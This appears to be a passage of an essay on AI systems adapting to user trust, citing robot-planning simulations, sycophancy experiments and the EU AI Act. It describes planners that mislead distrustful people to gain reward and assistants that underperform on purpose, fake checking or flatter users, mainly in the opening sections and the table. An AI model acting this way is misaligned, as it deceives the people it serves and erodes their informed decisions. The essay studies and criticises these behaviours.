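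A planner that optimizes only for mission success will therefore mislead a distrustful person. Each piece of bad advice also lowers her trust, which makes her next reaction easier to predict. Even at medium trust, the planner can gain influence faster by losing trust than by earning it. This version of the Beta model gives a failure a weight of 20 and a success a weight of 10. If both parameters start at 50, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.55, so good advice will work 55% of the time. One failure lowers trust to 0.42, so advising the opposite of the desired action will work 58% of the time.

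To remedy this, Guo and colleagues gave the planner a bonus whenever its advice turned out to be right. The bonus at site *k* was 80 / (1 + *e*^(0.5*k*)), which falls from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. The robot then gave straightforward advice in most situations when several sites remained, but still misled distrustful people at the last site. When the robot was accurate and trust started at 0.67, the bonus hardly changed the average mission score (−801 instead of −798). When trust started at 0.33, the bonus lowered the score from −768 to −833.

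The problem disappears if distrustful people ignore the robot and use their own judgement, because the robot then gains nothing by misleading them. Guo and colleagues did not run a study with people to test which assumption is more realistic. Reversed advice also requires two options, and advice about whether to change jobs may have no single opposite. The simulation is more useful as a warning that a planner will mislead people whenever its model predicts that this will work and its reward does not penalize doing so.

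Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, refined the remedy. They give each state of trust a score Φ and set the bonus for each step at

*γ*Φ(new state) − Φ(old state),

where *γ* discounts later rewards. Without discounting, all the bonuses add up to the final score minus the first, so the robot can't collect extra points by repeatedly losing and regaining trust. By limiting how much the final score can vary, a designer can also cap how much task performance the robot gives up. However, both remedies use a model in which a robot gains trust only by performing well. An assistant with the same bonus could earn it by pleasing its user.

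### Honest and deceptive ways to change trust

An assistant has its own ways of creating false impressions:

| What the assistant does | What the user may wrongly believe | An honest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives a worse answer on purpose** | It is less capable than it is | State how often it is right on such questions |
| **Pretends to make an effort** | It has checked the answer | Check the answer and report the result |
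| **Withholds reasons** | There is little to say on the other side | Give the main reasons on both sides |
| **Flatters her** | Its praise is evidence that she is right | Judge her idea on its merits |

A deliberately worse answer would also be a poor way to lower trust. When the robot drops a sealed bottle, the person sees it fall and the bottle survives. But people overlooked most of the mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so many users might accept the bad answer and trust the assistant as much as before.

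One way to tell honest methods from deceptive ones is to ask whether they would still work if the user knew about them. A user who knew that the robot had dropped the bottles on purpose would have no reason to think it clumsy. An accurate success rate would still be informative if she knew why the assistant was showing it. The false "AI is thinking" message in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments fails this test. Their pause before a decision passes because it doesn't require the user to believe anything false.

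True statements can also mislead if the assistant selects them according to how much the user trusts it. Suppose it gives two users the same answer to the same question, but shows the doubtful user only reasons to accept the answer and the trusting user only reasons to reject it. Each reason may be true, but both users get a one-sided picture. The assistant could instead show both users all the main reasons and adapt only the order.

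### Protection and profit

The case for adapting to users' trust is that some of their mistakes are predictable. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. If a provider knows that its users make such mistakes, choosing not to adapt also affects them.

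The case against deliberately changing a user's trust is that it can be done covertly, and the company running the system may have different interests from its users. Losey and Sadigh illustrate this with a robot and a person who both want plates on a table but would each rather the other carried them. The robot can carry two at a time, but it brings one so that a trusting person will think it can't manage more and will fetch the rest. In one version, this raises the robot's reward from 2.4 to 2.8 and cuts the person's from 4 to 2. In another of their simulations, though, misleading people lowered the costs for both sides.

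Sycophancy can create such a conflict with assistants. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot's ability 8% more and its morals 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

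This experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people's reaction to criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one in a three-week study of 1,400 adults. The title states the study's main finding.

A company that trains its models on users' ratings, or measures success by how often users return, could therefore end up rewarding the behaviour that harms them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will correct this and suggest that regulators require audits for sycophancy before a model's release.

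Obvious flattery is a less reliable way to gain trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that agreeing with users raised their trust when the model's tone was neutral, but lowered it when the model also complimented them. *Personalized to Persuade* found that greetings, praise and emojis made an assistant less persuasive when it didn't also tailor its explanations to the user's background, and had no detectable effect on reliance. Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, linked compliments with persuasion. Agreement without compliments may be the greater risk, because users have less reason to notice it.

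### Disclosure, user control and honest cues

Defenders of adaptation could reply that assistants should disclose what they are doing, but the best evidence on disclosure is discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same banner plus a warning about harm to relationships and well-being. Both banners significantly lowered trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

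The experiment could have missed a small reduction, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, in how right people felt. The banners were general and stayed on screen throughout, so a specific notice at the right moment might work better. Still, the result is a problem for trust adaptation as well as for disclosure, because true information lowered people's trust without clearly reducing the chatbot's influence on them. The banners also made people less willing to use the chatbot again, which gives providers a reason not to show them.

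Another reply is to let users switch adaptation off and correct the assistant's estimate of their trust. This would make adaptation less covert, but people who prefer an approving assistant might switch off the warnings they most need.

Restricting assistants to honest cues is the best of the three replies, because it rules out deception even when users wouldn't notice it. It doesn't remove the provider's bias, since a company could reassure doubtful users promptly and rarely warn trusting ones. An outside auditor could test for this with questions whose answers are known, comparing how often the assistant corrects users who doubt a right answer with how often it corrects users who trust a wrong one.

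### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act prohibits only some manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that all of these conditions must be met.

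The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban can apply even without an intention to manipulate. Unplanned sycophancy could therefore fall under it if the other conditions hold. According to the online guide *Chapter II*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and a user's consent doesn't make a prohibited practice lawful. However, *Recital 29* of the Act says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

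The ban requires significant harm, so much deception falls outside it. A false "thinking" message before a school science question is deceptive but unlikely to cause such harm. Flattery that keeps someone paying for a subscription would probably fall outside the ban too. The ban could apply if a medical assistant pretended to check its advice and a patient then followed a dangerous recommendation.

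### Robot policies that assistants should not copy

Deliberately giving a wrong answer to lower a user's trust would be unacceptable in an assistant, even if it improved decisions on average. The user asked for a right answer, and a plain warning could serve the same purpose. For the same reason, an assistant should not recommend the opposite of the better choice. It also should not pretend that it can't do a task so that the user works harder, although a tutor could openly ask a student to try first.

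Maximizing trust is also unsuitable as a goal, because an assistant, like the delivery robot described earlier, might then deny its mistakes.

Starting with low-risk tasks is easier to defend. An agent could begin with steps that its user can check and undo, and explain why it starts there. The trust that the table-clearing robot gained by clearing the bottles was justified, because the robot could also handle the glass in the experiments with people. An agent that does easy steps well but hard ones badly would gain unjustified trust, unless it told the user how often it fails at the hard step before asking to take it.
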